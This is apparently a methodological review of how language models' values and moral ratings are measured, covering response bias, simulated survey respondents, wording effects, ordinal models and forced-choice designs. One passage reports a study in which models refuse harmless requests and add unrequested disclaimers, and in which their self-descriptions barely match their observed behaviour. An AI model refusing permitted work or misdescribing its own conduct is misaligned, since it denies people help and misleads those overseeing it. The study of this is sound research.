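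Whether the bias carries over to another questionnaire depends partly on its cause. Suppose a model has a trait score of 4 but misreads every reverse-keyed item as forward-keyed. It averages 4 on both kinds of item, and the formulas give a trait score of 3 and a bias of 1. A model with no leaning on the trait and a real bias of 1 would get the same estimates. The misreading would not affect scores on the MFQ-30, which has no reverse-keyed items.

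Two findings suggest that misreading of reverse-keyed items is not the main explanation. Leaving out the reverse-keyed items that contain a negation such as "not" changed the models' correlations by at most 0.08. Each model's biases were also fairly stable in direction and size, especially within one questionnaire. If a model that describes itself as agreeable and calm were misreading these items, its bias would be positive on agreeableness and negative on neuroticism.

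A questionnaire without reverse-keyed items can still provide some information because, as with centring, a bias that is the same for every item cancels out of the differences between a model's scores. Costa and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 averaged 4.25 on care and 0.98 on purity, and a constant bias could not produce that gap of 3.27 points. GPT-4.1 Nano's five scores all fell between 3.13 and 3.95, which could mean that the model treats all five foundations as important, or that it answers a little above the middle whatever the question. The MFQ-30 includes a check item about being good at maths, and a model that rates it highly is probably not responding to content. But this is one item, and it cannot reveal a bias towards low numbers, because the right answer is already at the bottom of the scale.

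Earlier results from Song and colleagues suggest that content affects models' answers to the PVQ. If a model only leaned towards one end of the scale, knowing which value an item measures would not help to predict the item's rating. Across their eight models, the ten values explained on average 53% of the variation in ratings of the PVQ-40's items, compared with 23% if the items had been sorted at random. For one model, GPT-OSS-20B, the values explained only 20%. Song and colleagues had averaged the answers over both orders of the scale, which removes some kinds of lean. Their result is compatible with that of Meyer and colleagues, since a model can rank its values clearly and still differ from other models mainly in how high it rates everything.

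To measure the bias directly, researchers would have to write moral statements with opposite meanings and check that people treat them as opposites. Forced choices between statements would avoid ratings.

### Models playing human respondents

Researchers also simulate survey samples by asking models to answer as particular people. They can then compare the model's answers with those people's own. A response bias that affects all the simulated people equally shifts their average without creating differences between them.

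In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested 37 models against a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees. The survey had 68 items on attitudes to change, engagement and performance at work. Each model received the profiles of 100 of these employees, including age, education and position, and answered as each of them. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), they then extended the comparison to 47 models that generate text and 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each answer.

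In both audits, the models used the middle of the scale too much and the ends too little.

| | People | Median of 47 text-generating models |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at either end of the scale | 27% | 3% |
| Answers at the midpoint | 21% | 38% |
| Standard deviation of answers to an item, relative to people | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Average on forward-keyed items minus average on reverse-keyed items | 2.00 | 1.20 |

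The models had been prompted to use the full range of answers. In the first audit, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tried giving them examples of real people's answers and an explicit instruction to avoid bias, but neither closed the gap.

Too little spread in simulated survey answers can make the results look more convincing than those from real respondents. If a simulated survey reproduces the true difference between two groups but its standard deviation is 0.54 times the human one, Cohen's *d* comes out 1.85 times too large. Cronbach's alpha was also higher than in the human data for 79% of the combinations of model and subscale. Reduced spread would distort averages on a moral questionnaire in the same way as midpoint responding, but neither audit included moral items.

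A general tendency to agree, or acquiescence, was less important. In the first audit, the models' acquiescence was on average only 0.24 human standard deviations above people's, with individual models ranging from 0.54 below to 1.26 above. Within each of 31 models, ratings of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items were negatively correlated, as they are for people. This is consistent with the positive correlations that Meyer and colleagues found across models, because each model has its own bias, and a bias that stays the same throughout one model's answers cannot affect a correlation within them.

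Some decision models seemed to misread reverse-keyed items. Microsoft-Decision-1 gave the statement "I usually resist new ideas" an average of 3.86 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.86 among the employees. Its averages for forward-keyed items were much closer to theirs. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė think a failure to process reversed wording explains this better than a habit of agreeing does. Such a model might look fairly normal on a moral questionnaire with only forward-keyed items.

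In an exploratory comparison, the typical standard deviation of answers to an item was 0.46 times the human value for 11 recent models and 0.56 times for 36 older ones. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but it gives no reason to expect newer models to compress their answers less.

In the first audit, changing only whether a character was a manager still moved the simulated scores in the same direction as the real difference between managers and other employees in 99.6% of cases. The average change was 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46. Averages over simulated groups can therefore show the correct direction of a known difference even when the individual answers are too similar.

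### Language, wording and the format of the scale

Changing the language of a questionnaire can change how models compare. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models the Political Compass in English, Spanish and French, without assigning them a political identity. This questionnaire has 62 statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and places respondents on an economic and a social axis.

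Among the ten pairs formed by the five models, four or five reversed order on each axis in Spanish and French compared with English. GPT-3.5 moved from −5.65 to −0.87 on the economic axis between English and French, while Qwen-2.5 moved only from −6.28 to −5.96. Some reversals mean little because the models were nearly tied. For example, GPT-4o and Mistral Large were only 0.06 apart on the social axis in English.

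The official translations might have caused these shifts, so Levy Yeyati and colleagues retranslated the English questionnaire by machine. Of the 13 shifts that did not depend on a few particular items, 12 kept their direction and remained robust. Individual estimates changed, but the overall pattern therefore does not come from one translation.

Other questionnaires can give different results. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Weeber and colleagues, who used 239 statements from voting advice websites in five European languages and found very few significant differences. But the study covered only the six of fifteen models that had passed its robustness tests, so its findings may apply more to stable models than to models in general.

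Language also affects the answers models give when they play other people. In their first audit, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had models answer the survey as the same characters in Lithuanian and in English. The item averages differed by 0.26 points, about five times the difference between two runs in the same language. Splitting the survey into 12 separate prompts instead of presenting it in one also moved Llama 4 Maverick's scores by 1.26 standard deviations on average.

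The number of answer options can also matter, though the most detailed evidence comes from models scoring texts, not answering questionnaires. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five models score texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 scales. The scales varied in their number of points (3, 5, 11 or 21), whether they allowed decimals and whether they included negative numbers. Changing one of these features moved a text's score by about 10% of the scale's length and put about 20% of texts in a different category (low, middle or high).

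On a scale from 1 to 5, 10% of the range is 0.4 points. The average over many texts can change by less, because some scores rise while others fall. Toxicity was the most sensitive scale, with 29% to 40% of texts changing category. It was also the only one that ran from absence to a high degree instead of between two opposites. Kirgis also had models judge short texts on this kind of scale, from "not at all wrong" to "extremely wrong", so those ratings of wrongdoing may be similarly sensitive. The relevance half of the MFQ-30 has the same kind of scale but a different task.

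As with groups of people, these comparisons alone cannot distinguish a change in judgment from a change in thresholds. Levy Yeyati and colleagues say their analysis is not a formal test of measurement invariance. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tried such a test in their first audit, to compare simulated employees with real ones, but left it out because the statistical models did not converge reliably. These tests also need many respondents in each group, and a model that answers as itself is only one respondent.

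Correcting for response bias with anchoring vignettes would require only the model's own answers. But the method assumes response consistency, meaning that respondents use the scale the same way to rate themselves and the characters in the vignettes. This is doubtful for a model like DeepSeek, which treated questions about its own ambition as if they were about being an AI.

### Questionnaire answers and generated text

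Even an unbiased rating might not predict what a model writes when nobody asks about its values. Song and colleagues found only a weak correlation between models' PVQ profiles and the values in their likely replies to everyday questions. In contrast, human participants who completed a short PVQ and rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking tended to identify with replies that matched their profiles.

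One possible reason for the gap is that models recognize what a questionnaire item measures. Song and colleagues showed models an item and a definition of a value or trait, and asked whether they matched. On a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.69 for the PVQ-40 and 0.09 for the everyday questions and replies. A model that recognizes an item about benevolence can consistently give the answer its training favours without favouring benevolence in other situations.

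To test this, the researchers rewrote the items to make their subject less obvious. On the personality questionnaire, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The traits then explained 24% of the variation in ratings, down from 49%. For the PVQ-40, the corresponding share fell only from 53% to 43%, which could be due to chance. Recognition therefore explains much of the consistency in the personality answers, but the evidence is weaker for the values answers.

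Asking models to play people of a certain age, gender, education or political orientation produced a similar gap between questionnaire answers and generated replies. On the PVQ-40, the resulting changes in the models' profiles resembled real differences between such groups in the European Social Survey, with an average similarity of 0.60 on a scale from −1 to 1. In the generated replies, the similarity was −0.03. A researcher who relied only on the questionnaire would conclude that the models could imitate these groups' values.

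The low agreement might partly reflect a weakness in the measure based on generated text. The models did not assign similar probabilities to replies associated with the same value, and a score that combines unrelated items is unlikely to correlate strongly with other measures. Human ratings of the same replies grouped by value only slightly. The study is therefore better evidence that PVQ scores fail to predict these replies than that the replies reveal the models' real values.

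In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) addressed another objection, that human questionnaires cover things that don't apply to models. Contreras wrote 300 items about behaviour typical of language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers formed five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The models also wrote 2,500 replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies.

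The models' descriptions of themselves were very stable. Scores from different runs correlated at 0.965 or higher, and alpha was at least 0.93 for every factor. Although about half of the agree–disagree items were reverse-keyed, the high alpha does not rule out response bias, so it need not contradict Meyer and colleagues. Contreras kept only the 100 items that fitted one factor clearly and set the direction of each from the models' answers. If bias had made a model agree with both a statement and its opposite, this procedure could have counted both answers in the same direction.

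The self-descriptions barely matched the human ratings, with an average correlation of 0.09 across the five factors (interval −0.07 to 0.18). The human ratings had an average correlation of 0.51 with those of three language models acting as judges, so the mismatch was not because the behaviour was impossible to judge. For guardedness, which people rated most reliably, the correlation with the self-descriptions was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

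Verbosity was a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 was fairly high given how noisy the human ratings were, though with only 25 models the interval still included zero. Self-rated verbosity seemed to predict whether people found that the model added things nobody had asked for, but it was almost unrelated to the number of words the model wrote (0.12).

Other studies also report that scores are stable or useful. In the first audit by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 23 of 31 models were at least as consistent across repeated runs as people are when they retake a survey. But bias is stable too, so consistency is not evidence that a score measures a value. Predicting real outcomes is a harder test. Simulated answers from four of the 37 models predicted real employees' performance ratings from their attitudes and engagement about as well as real answers did, while those from 20 models did worse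 than guessing the average. Meyer and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Serapio-García and colleagues, who reported reliable and valid personality scores for some models and found that prompting a model to have a certain personality changed the text it wrote. This shows that an instruction can affect both ratings and writing, but not that a model's ratings predict its behaviour without such an instruction.

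Whether a questionnaire score seems to predict a model's behaviour can also depend on who judges the behaviour. In Contreras's study, models' self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with language-model judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. The difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.04), and Contreras treats it as suggestive. If it is real, researchers who use one language model to check another's questionnaire scores could find support for those scores that human readers would not confirm.

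## Ordinal models of moral ratings

An ordinal model estimates the thresholds between answers instead of assuming the answers are equally spaced. For Likert items, researchers mostly use cumulative models, which work with the share of people who chose a given answer or a lower one. One of these is the ordered probit, also called the cumulative probit, which in its simplest form can be fitted by hand.

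### From answer shares to thresholds

Suppose 10% of a group choose the lowest of five answers, and 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% choose the next four, in order. If the group's judgments follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, the lowest threshold is the point with 10% of the curve below it, which is −1.28. The same method gives the other three thresholds.

| Answer | Share | Share at or below | Threshold above this answer |
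|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | −1.28 |
| 2 | 20% | 30% | −0.52 |
| 3 | 40% | 70% | 0.52 |
| 4 | 20% | 90% | 1.28 |
| 5 | 10% | 100% | none |

Answer 3 covers 1.05 units of the latent scale, while answers 2 and 4 cover only 0.76 each, so the steps are unequal.

Real ratings can be more uneven. In *Notes on the Bayesian cumulative probit*, Kurz (2021) fitted the model to 200 people's answers to five neuroticism items, each with six categories. Answer 3 covered 0.32 units, less than half as much as answer 2 (0.69) or answer 4 (0.67). Taylor and colleagues reanalysed 81,199 1-to-7 ratings of how similar pairs of letters look. Answer 6 covered 1.46 units and answer 4 only 0.55.

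These widths depend on the assumed shape of the latent distribution. In the example, which uses a normal curve, the middle answer is 1.39 times as wide as its neighbours. With a logistic curve, which has slightly heavier tails, the ratio is 1.26, and with a flat distribution it is 2. All three reproduce the five shares exactly, because four thresholds can match any five shares. Another shape could make the steps equal, so a single group's answers to a single item can't show whether they are.

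### Fixing the origin and the unit

The probability of answering $k$ or lower is

$$P(Y\le k)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_k-\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

Adding the same number to $\mu$ and all the thresholds leaves this probability unchanged. So does multiplying $\mu$, $\sigma$ and the thresholds by the same positive number. The answers therefore can't determine the latent scale's zero or unit, so the analyst has to fix both, which statisticians call identifying the model.

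Researchers usually give one reference group a mean of 0 and an SD of 1. Kruschke instead fixed the outer thresholds of the film ratings at 1.5 and 4.5, which keeps the results close to the familiar rating numbers. Under Kruschke's convention, the example group has a mean of 3, an SD of 1.17 and inner thresholds at 2.39 and 3.61, but the predictions are identical under both conventions.

A latent mean of 0 doesn't show that people are neutral about a statement. Researchers can't compare latent means from two studies that each set their own group's mean to 0 unless something links the two scales.

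### Comparing groups

To compare groups, the analyst lets the latent mean depend on a predictor. If $x$ is 0 for the reference group and 1 for a second group, then $\mu=\beta x$, and $\beta$ is the difference between the groups' latent means, measured in standard deviations. With the thresholds above and a $\beta$ of 0.5, the second group's shares would be 4%, 12%, 36%, 27% and 22%.

The model can now fail to fit the answers, because it uses one number to account for the differences at all four cuts. An example comes from the 2006 General Social Survey, which asked Americans whether the government should fund stem-cell research.

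| Religious beliefs | Definitely not | Probably not | Probably | Definitely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (272 people) | 9% | 15% | 50% | 26% |
| Liberal (289 people) | 8% | 11% | 39% | 42% |

To compare the groups at each cut, one can convert their cumulative shares into positions on a bell curve, as in the first table, and subtract. The difference is 0.08 at the lowest cut, 0.19 at the next and 0.44 at the highest. If the groups differed only in their latent means, it would be the same at every cut apart from sampling error.

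A difference in spread could explain this pattern. If the moderates' latent distribution has a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, a liberal distribution with a mean of 0.40 and an SD of 1.23 reproduces all the liberals' cumulative shares to within about 0.1 percentage points. The evidence for unequal spreads is modest, at a little over two standard errors. If the spreads are unequal, Bond and Lang's argument applies, and stretching the bottom of the latent scale could reverse the order of the means.

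Analysts usually estimate the spread $\sigma$ through its logarithm, which keeps $\sigma$ positive. Allowing spreads to differ between groups or items can make little difference to the results. Kurz found that men scored 0.22 below women on neuroticism when the model assumed equal spreads and 0.20 below when it allowed unequal ones. Cohen's *d*, calculated from the ordinary averages, was also 0.22. In the letter data, Taylor and colleagues found a correlation of 0.997 between the latent means from models with equal and unequal spreads. The equal-spread model took minutes to fit instead of hours.

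Ordinal models can include several predictors and their interactions, which standard rank-based tests handle poorly. Many researchers in human–computer interaction use the aligned rank transform for this purpose, and Syiem and Velloso counted 60 such analyses in their sample. But that method calculates mean ratings before it ranks the data, so it still treats the ratings as interval data.

### Respondents and items

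When each person rates several statements, the ratings are not independent. Analysts therefore add an effect $u_i$ for each respondent and $v_j$ for each item:

$$\mu_{ij}=\beta x_i+u_i+v_j.$$

Ordinal models with person and item effects usually assume that each set of effects follows its own normal distribution, which pulls extreme estimates based on little data towards the average. In Kurz's data, the person effects had a standard deviation of 1.04 and the item effects had one of 0.21.

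Adding respondent effects also changes the unit of the latent scale from the SD of all judgments together to the SD of what remains after accounting for differences between people. Kurz's lowest and highest thresholds moved from −0.94 and 1.32 to −1.33 and 1.86 for this reason alone. Coefficients grow in the same way, so an effect of 0.5 from a model with respondent effects isn't comparable to an effect of 0.5 from one without them.

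The meaning of a respondent effect depends on the study's purpose. Taylor and colleagues wanted to describe letters and words, so the effect was a nuisance, and removing it improved the item estimates when raters varied more than items did. In a value survey, the respondent effect is the result of interest, but like an average rating, it combines how strongly a person holds a value with any tendency to choose high answers.

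### Several items and the graded response model

Items can also differ in where their thresholds lie and in how closely their answers follow the value that they measure. The graded response model, which the psychometrician Fumiko Samejima introduced in 1969, allows for both. In its probit form, the probability that person $i$ answers above category $k$ on item $j$ is

$$P(Y_{ij}>k)=\Phi\bigl(a_j(\theta_i-b_{jk})\bigr),$$

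where $\theta_i$ is the person's position on the value and $b_{jk}$ are the item's own thresholds. The discrimination $a_j$ is high if small differences in the value make a large difference to the answers.

When items differ in discrimination, people with the same total can receive different scores. For example, two yes-or-no items might both have thresholds at 0 but discriminations of 2 and 0.5. If people's positions are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, someone who agrees only with the first item has an expected position of 0.48, and someone who agrees only with the second has one of −0.48, although their sum scores are equal.

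Each foundation on the MFQ-30 has six items with six response options each, so the ordinal model needs 30 thresholds and six discriminations per foundation. A survey of 1,282 Norwegians can provide enough data to estimate these parameters, but six language models can't. A researcher could estimate the thresholds from people's answers and use them to score the language models, but this would assume that language models divide the scale at the same points as people.

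The graded response model does not remove acquiescence. If every item has the same key, it becomes part of $\theta_i$.

### Thresholds that differ between respondents

The models described so far let thresholds vary between items but not between people or groups. If an ordinal model uses the same thresholds for Norwegians and Americans, any difference in how the two groups anchor the scale will appear as a difference in values. Separating anchoring from values still requires outside information, such as anchoring vignettes.

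Ratings contain some information about how widely a person spreads their answers. Taylor and colleagues modeled each rater with a separate latent spread, and in the letter data this spread varied more between raters than between letter pairs. But a large spread could come from careless answers or from a preference for the ends of the scale.

Estimating a full set of thresholds for each person requires many ratings per person. Software can also limit which models researchers can fit. Kurz noted in 2021 that the R package brms could estimate separate thresholds for each item but could not treat thresholds as varying around a common average.

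### Sequential and adjacent-category models

A sequential model suits answers that people can reach only by passing through the lower ones. For example, a survey might record whether someone has never given to a charity, has given once, or has given repeatedly. The model estimates the chance of stopping at each stage:

$$P(Y=k)=F(\tau_k-\mu)\prod_{j<k}\bigl(1-F(\tau_j-\mu)\bigr),$$

where $F$ is the cumulative curve of the assumed distribution. People who rate their agreement with a statement don't normally go through such stages, so the cumulative model is usually the more natural choice for Likert items.

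An adjacent-category model describes the choice between each answer and the next one up. Psychometricians use it widely, mostly for its mathematical convenience, since it is hard to think of a process in people's minds that would produce it. It fits the way language models choose digits better. If a model gives digit $n$ a raw score of $z_n$, then at temperature $T$

$$\ln\frac{p_{n+1}}{p_n}=\frac{z_{n+1}-z_n}{T},$$

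which is the quantity that the logistic version describes.

### The trolley-problem ratings

The best-known teaching example of an ordinal model uses moral ratings of trolley problems, in which a person can usually save several people by causing or allowing harm to someone else. According to the codebook *Trolley*, the data came from the psychologist Fiery Cushman. They contain 9,930 ratings from 331 volunteers, who each read 30 scenarios online and rated how appropriate the behaviour was from 1 to 7. The scenarios were built from 12 basic stories.

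In *Statistical Rethinking*, McElreath (2015) defines the three principles that the scenarios test. Under the action principle, harm caused by acting is worse than the same harm caused by doing nothing. Under the intention principle, harm intended as a means to a goal is worse than harm foreseen as a side effect. Under the contact principle, harm caused through physical contact is worse than the same harm caused without it.

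McElreath (2022), in *Statistical Rethinking 2022 Lecture 11*, fits a cumulative logit model, which replaces the bell curve with a logistic curve:

$$\ln\frac{P(R\le k)}{P(R>k)}=\alpha_k-(\beta_A A+\beta_I I+\beta_C C).$$

$A$, $I$ and $C$ are 1 if a scenario involves action, intention or contact and 0 otherwise. The six thresholds $\alpha_k$ are −2.82, −2.14, −1.56, −0.54, 0.13 and 1.04, so answer 4 covers almost twice as much of the latent scale as answer 3.

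The estimated effects are −0.69 for action, −0.71 for intention and −0.94 for contact, all clearly below zero. They are differences in log-odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Intention multiplies the odds of a rating at or below any given number by $e^{0.71}$, or about 2. For a scenario with none of the three features, the model predicts that 26% of people answer 7 and that the average rating is 5.0. Adding intention alone lowers these figures to 15% and 4.3.

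Contact is a special kind of action in these data, but the scenarios with contact have $A$ set to 0, so the contact coefficient of −0.94 compares harm through contact with doing nothing. The contact principle concerns the difference between action with contact and action without it, which is only −0.94 + 0.69 = −0.25.

In his earlier lecture, McElreath also fits a model in which the effect of intention can depend on action and contact. It predicts new ratings much better, by 161 points (standard error 26) on a standard measure, WAIC. The table shows the model's latent shifts and the ratings they imply.

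| Scenario | Latent shift | Answer 1 | Answer 7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction, harm not intended | 0 | 7% | 22% | 4.8 |
| Inaction, harm intended | −0.28 | 9% | 18% | 4.5 |
| Action without contact, not intended | −0.47 | 10% | 15% | 4.3 |
| Action without contact, intended | −1.20 | 19% | 8% | 3.6 |
| Contact, not intended | −0.33 | 9% | 17% | 4.5 |
| Contact, intended | −1.88 | 32% | 4% | 2.9 |

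Contact makes intended harm considerably worse (−1.88 compared with −1.20) but does not make unintended harm worse. The simpler model's single contact coefficient averages these two effects.

Without a separate term for gender, a model can give a misleading comparison of men and women. When McElreath lets the three effects differ by gender, they are larger for women (for action, −0.88 compared with −0.53 for men). But this model assumes that men and women give the same ratings to scenarios with none of the three features. If men tend to rate every scenario higher, the model can fit this only by making the three effects smaller for men.

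A later version adds age and education, with separate effects for each gender, and the pattern reverses: the action effect is −0.56 for women and −0.81 for men. The education term seems to be responsible, because it lets the general level of the ratings differ between women and men. For people with a bachelor's degree, it lowers women's latent ratings by 0.46 and raises men's by 0.30. The first result therefore probably reflected a general difference in ratings more than a difference in how strongly women and men apply the three principles.

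McElreath also cautions that volunteering may depend on people's age, education and gender, which can create associations among these traits in the sample that don't exist in the population. The models treat all 9,930 ratings as unrelated, although each person gave 30 of them. Their narrow intervals are therefore weak evidence of how far the effects would generalize to new people and new stories.

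### Ordinal models of language models' ratings

Studies of language models' moral profiles usually average the answers. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It tested whether discussion makes models more willing to accept harm for the greater good. Six models rated moral dilemmas from 1 to 7, either alone or in groups of two or three copies of the same model. The groups discussed each dilemma for up to six rounds, and each copy then reflected privately and gave a final rating. The researchers ran each trial three times.

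In a cumulative logit model with effects for the dilemmas, discussion raised the latent rating by 0.31 (standard error 0.046) across all language models. This multiplies the odds of a rating above any given number by about 1.4. The effect was 0.59 for personal dilemmas, such as pushing someone to their death to save five others. It was not significant for impersonal ones, such as flipping a switch.

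The table shows the estimated difference between group and solo ratings for each model, on the dilemmas and on the two parts of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale.

| Model | Dilemmas | Instrumental harm | Impartial beneficence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | 3.35 | −0.27 |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | −0.43 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 1.63 | −5.36 |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 2.61 | −0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 1.43 | −0.23 |
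| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 | 1.67 | −1.15 |

All six estimates for the dilemmas are larger than the pooled estimate of 0.31. This may be because the published formula for the pooled analysis has no term for which model gave a rating. Differences between models then add to the unexplained spread, which makes the latent unit larger and the coefficient smaller. The formula also has no term for the conversation. Copies that took part in the same discussion are likely to give similar ratings, so the standard errors may be too small.

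Keshmirian and colleagues report that impartial beneficence increased significantly in groups when they pooled the models, but five of the six separate estimates are negative, three of them significantly. Either the sign has a different meaning in this part of the table, or the pooled result conflicts with the separate estimates. Publishing the counts for each answer would settle the question.

Effect sizes are also hard to compare between models, because the latent unit depends on how much a model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose a model answers 4 with 60% probability and 5 with 40% at temperature 1. The log-odds of a 5 are then −0.41. They become −0.81 at temperature 0.5 and −4.05 at 0.1, although the model's underlying scores for the two answers haven't changed. Keshmirian and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 for GPT-4.1 and the software's default settings for the other models.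 Part of the difference between Gemma 3's effect of 1.65 and GPT-4.1's 0.57 could therefore come from the size of the unit.

Other researchers use ordinal models to check a conventional analysis. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) had 505 people and three language models rate the logical accuracy of news comments on a five-point scale. People gave faulty arguments an average rating of 3.35 when they were labeled as written by a human and 2.53 when they were labeled as written by AI. The main analysis used linear models, and cumulative models led to the same conclusions. The agreement is unsurprising for a difference of 0.8 points in the middle of the scale.

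### When a model always gives the same answer

Suppose a language model answers 5 in all 100 runs, and a researcher places it on the latent scale from the first example, where the top threshold is 1.28 and the SD is 1. The probability of 100 answers of 5 is

$$\Phi(\mu-1.28)^{100}.$$

The probability that every run gives the top rating is below 5% if the model's position $\mu$ is lower than about 3.2. It is 72% at a position of 4, 99% at 5, and practically 100% at 10 or 1,000. If every run does give the top rating, we can therefore infer a lower bound on the position but no upper bound. More runs with the same result only raise the lower bound, to about 4.0 for 1,000 runs.

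Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit such models, has no finite solution here, so the software either fails or stops at an arbitrary large number. A Bayesian analysis gives a finite estimate by combining the ratings with a prior, a distribution that describes which positions are plausible before seeing the ratings. But the estimate then depends largely on the prior. With a bell-curve prior centred on 0, the estimated position is 3.6 if the prior's SD is 1 and 6.6 if it is 5.

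Even the lower bound of 3.2 depends on assuming that the model's answers vary as much as people's judgments do. If the model has its own, very small spread, any position above 1.28 fits. A shared spread is unrealistic, as constant answers in the middle of the scale show. With an SD of 1, no position gives more than a 40% chance of answering 3, so 100 answers of 3 would be practically impossible. With its own very small spread, a model that always answers 3 could be anywhere between −0.52 and 0.52.

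Taylor and colleagues found the same problem in human ratings. Everyone who rated the similarity of "o" and "j" answered 1, and the estimates of the pair's latent mean and spread were very uncertain. When they split the data in half, ordinary averages for such pairs agreed better between the halves than latent means did. They consider this agreement an illusion caused by the floor effect.

If a language model always gives the top answer, a researcher can report only that its position is above the top threshold. To find out how far above, the researcher needs statements that are harder to endorse, on which the model's answers begin to vary.

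### Statistical power and the assumed shape

Some researchers recommend ordinal models because they detect more real differences. Howcroft and Rieser (2021) tested this by simulation in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?* They fitted cumulative probit models to people's ratings of computer-generated text, then used the results to simulate experiments comparing two text generators. The experiments had 50, 100 or 500 texts per generator and 3 or 10 ratings per text. The ordinal model detected the difference more often than a linear model in every setting, especially when the difference was small and the ratings varied widely. With 50 texts per generator, it was about as powerful as the linear model with 100.

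This result probably overstates the usual gain because Howcroft and Rieser generated the ratings from the same kind of ordinal model they then tested. They also simulated only experiments with a real difference, so the simulation doesn't show whether the ordinal model produced more false positives.

The ordinal model's gain is much smaller in a simple comparison of two large groups with the same spread and slightly different latent means. If the answer shares are 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%, a comparison of averages needs less than 0.1% more people to match the ordinal model's power. If 60% of people choose the top answer and the other shares are 5%, 5%, 10% and 20%, it needs about 6% more. The doubling must therefore come from other features of the simulation, such as how the two models handle differences between raters and texts.

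The stronger reason to use an ordinal model is that it can reduce distortion from ceilings, uneven steps between response options and unequal spreads. How well it does so depends on the shape it assumes for the latent distribution. Taylor and colleagues simulated judgments with flat, lopsided and two-peaked distributions and analysed them with a model that assumed a bell curve. The latent means were still more accurate than average ratings. However, the judgments in each simulation had the same shape for every item, so the results are weaker evidence about comparisons between a group that broadly agrees and one that is split into two camps, or between people and a language model.

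### What to report

A reader can check an ordinal analysis of moral ratings if the study reports:

- how many times each group or model chose each answer to each item, along with the ordinary averages;
- the assumed latent shape, what fixes the origin and unit, and whether a positive coefficient means more agreement;
- which groups, models and items share thresholds, and whether their spreads can differ;
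- which effects the analysis includes for respondents, items and conversations;
- for language models, the temperature and the number of runs, and whether the analysis counts runs as respondents;
- the priors, with results under a wider one for any group or model whose answers hardly vary;
- how closely the predicted answer shares match the observed ones.

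## Rankings and forced choices in place of ratings

An ordinal model can't separate strongly held values from a habit of choosing high answers. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking respondents to compare statements instead of rating them one at a time. In a forced-choice question, the respondent picks whichever of two or more statements describes them better or matters more to them. In a ranking, they put several statements in order.

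### What a comparison cancels

Suppose a person's agreement is $v_1$ with a statement about care and $v_2$ with one about loyalty, and a tendency to agree adds $a$ to both. They choose the care statement if

$$(v_1+a)-(v_2+a)=v_1-v_2>0,$$

so the tendency has no effect. A plain choice also has no answer categories, so people cannot place thresholds differently and researchers don't have to number the answers.

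The same subtraction removes real differences in how much people care overall. As *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) points out, choice probabilities in these models depend only on differences in strength between options, so adding the same amount to every option leaves the probabilities unchanged. As with centring, someone who cares intensely about two values can therefore look the same as someone who cares mildly about both.

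Rankings and forced choices do not remove a bias that favours particular statements. If a statement about care sounds more admirable than the alternative, a respondent who wants to make a good impression will choose it whatever they think.

The simplest scoring method counts how often a person chooses each value. *Integration of the Forced-Choice Questionnaire and the Likert Scale* explains that everyone then gets the same total, which makes the scores "ipsative". With four values and one question for each pair, everyone has six points to distribute. A person who gives three points to care may value it less than a person who gives it one, if the second person holds all four values more strongly.

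### Recovering scores with a Thurstonian model

Thurstonian models, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, try to recover scores that researchers can compare between people. In the version set out in *Bayesian Thurstonian IRT Modeling*, each statement $i$ has a utility for each person:

$$t_i=\mu_i+\lambda_i\theta_a+\varepsilon_i.$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the statement's general appeal, $\theta_a$ is how strongly the person holds the value it measures, $\lambda_i$ is the statement's loading on that value, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random error. The person chooses the statement with the higher utility, so the probability of choosing $i$ over a statement $k$ about value $b$ is

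$$P(i\text{ over }k)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_k+\lambda_i\theta_a-\lambda_k\theta_b}{\sqrt{\psi_i^2+\psi_k^2}}\right),$$

where $\psi_i^2$ and $\psi_k^2$ are the error variances. The model treats a ranking as a set of such choices. For example, *Development of a Forced-Choice Personality Inventory via Thurstonian Item Response Theory (TIRT)* converts a person's most and least favoured of three statements into three pairwise results.

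If both loadings are 1, the choice depends on $\theta_a-\theta_b$, which still doesn't determine the overall level. A reverse-keyed statement can supply the level, because if $k$ has a loading of −1, the choice depends on $\theta_a+\theta_b$. If a person's choices imply a difference of 1 and a sum of 3, their values must be 2 and 1.

But respondents can easily fake their answer to a pair that sets "I help people in need" against "I let my friends down." If researchers avoid such pairs, they can estimate the overall level of a respondent's values only from unequal loadings, which provide much less information. With loadings of 0.9 and 0.6, raising both values by one unit changes the difference in utility by only 0.3.

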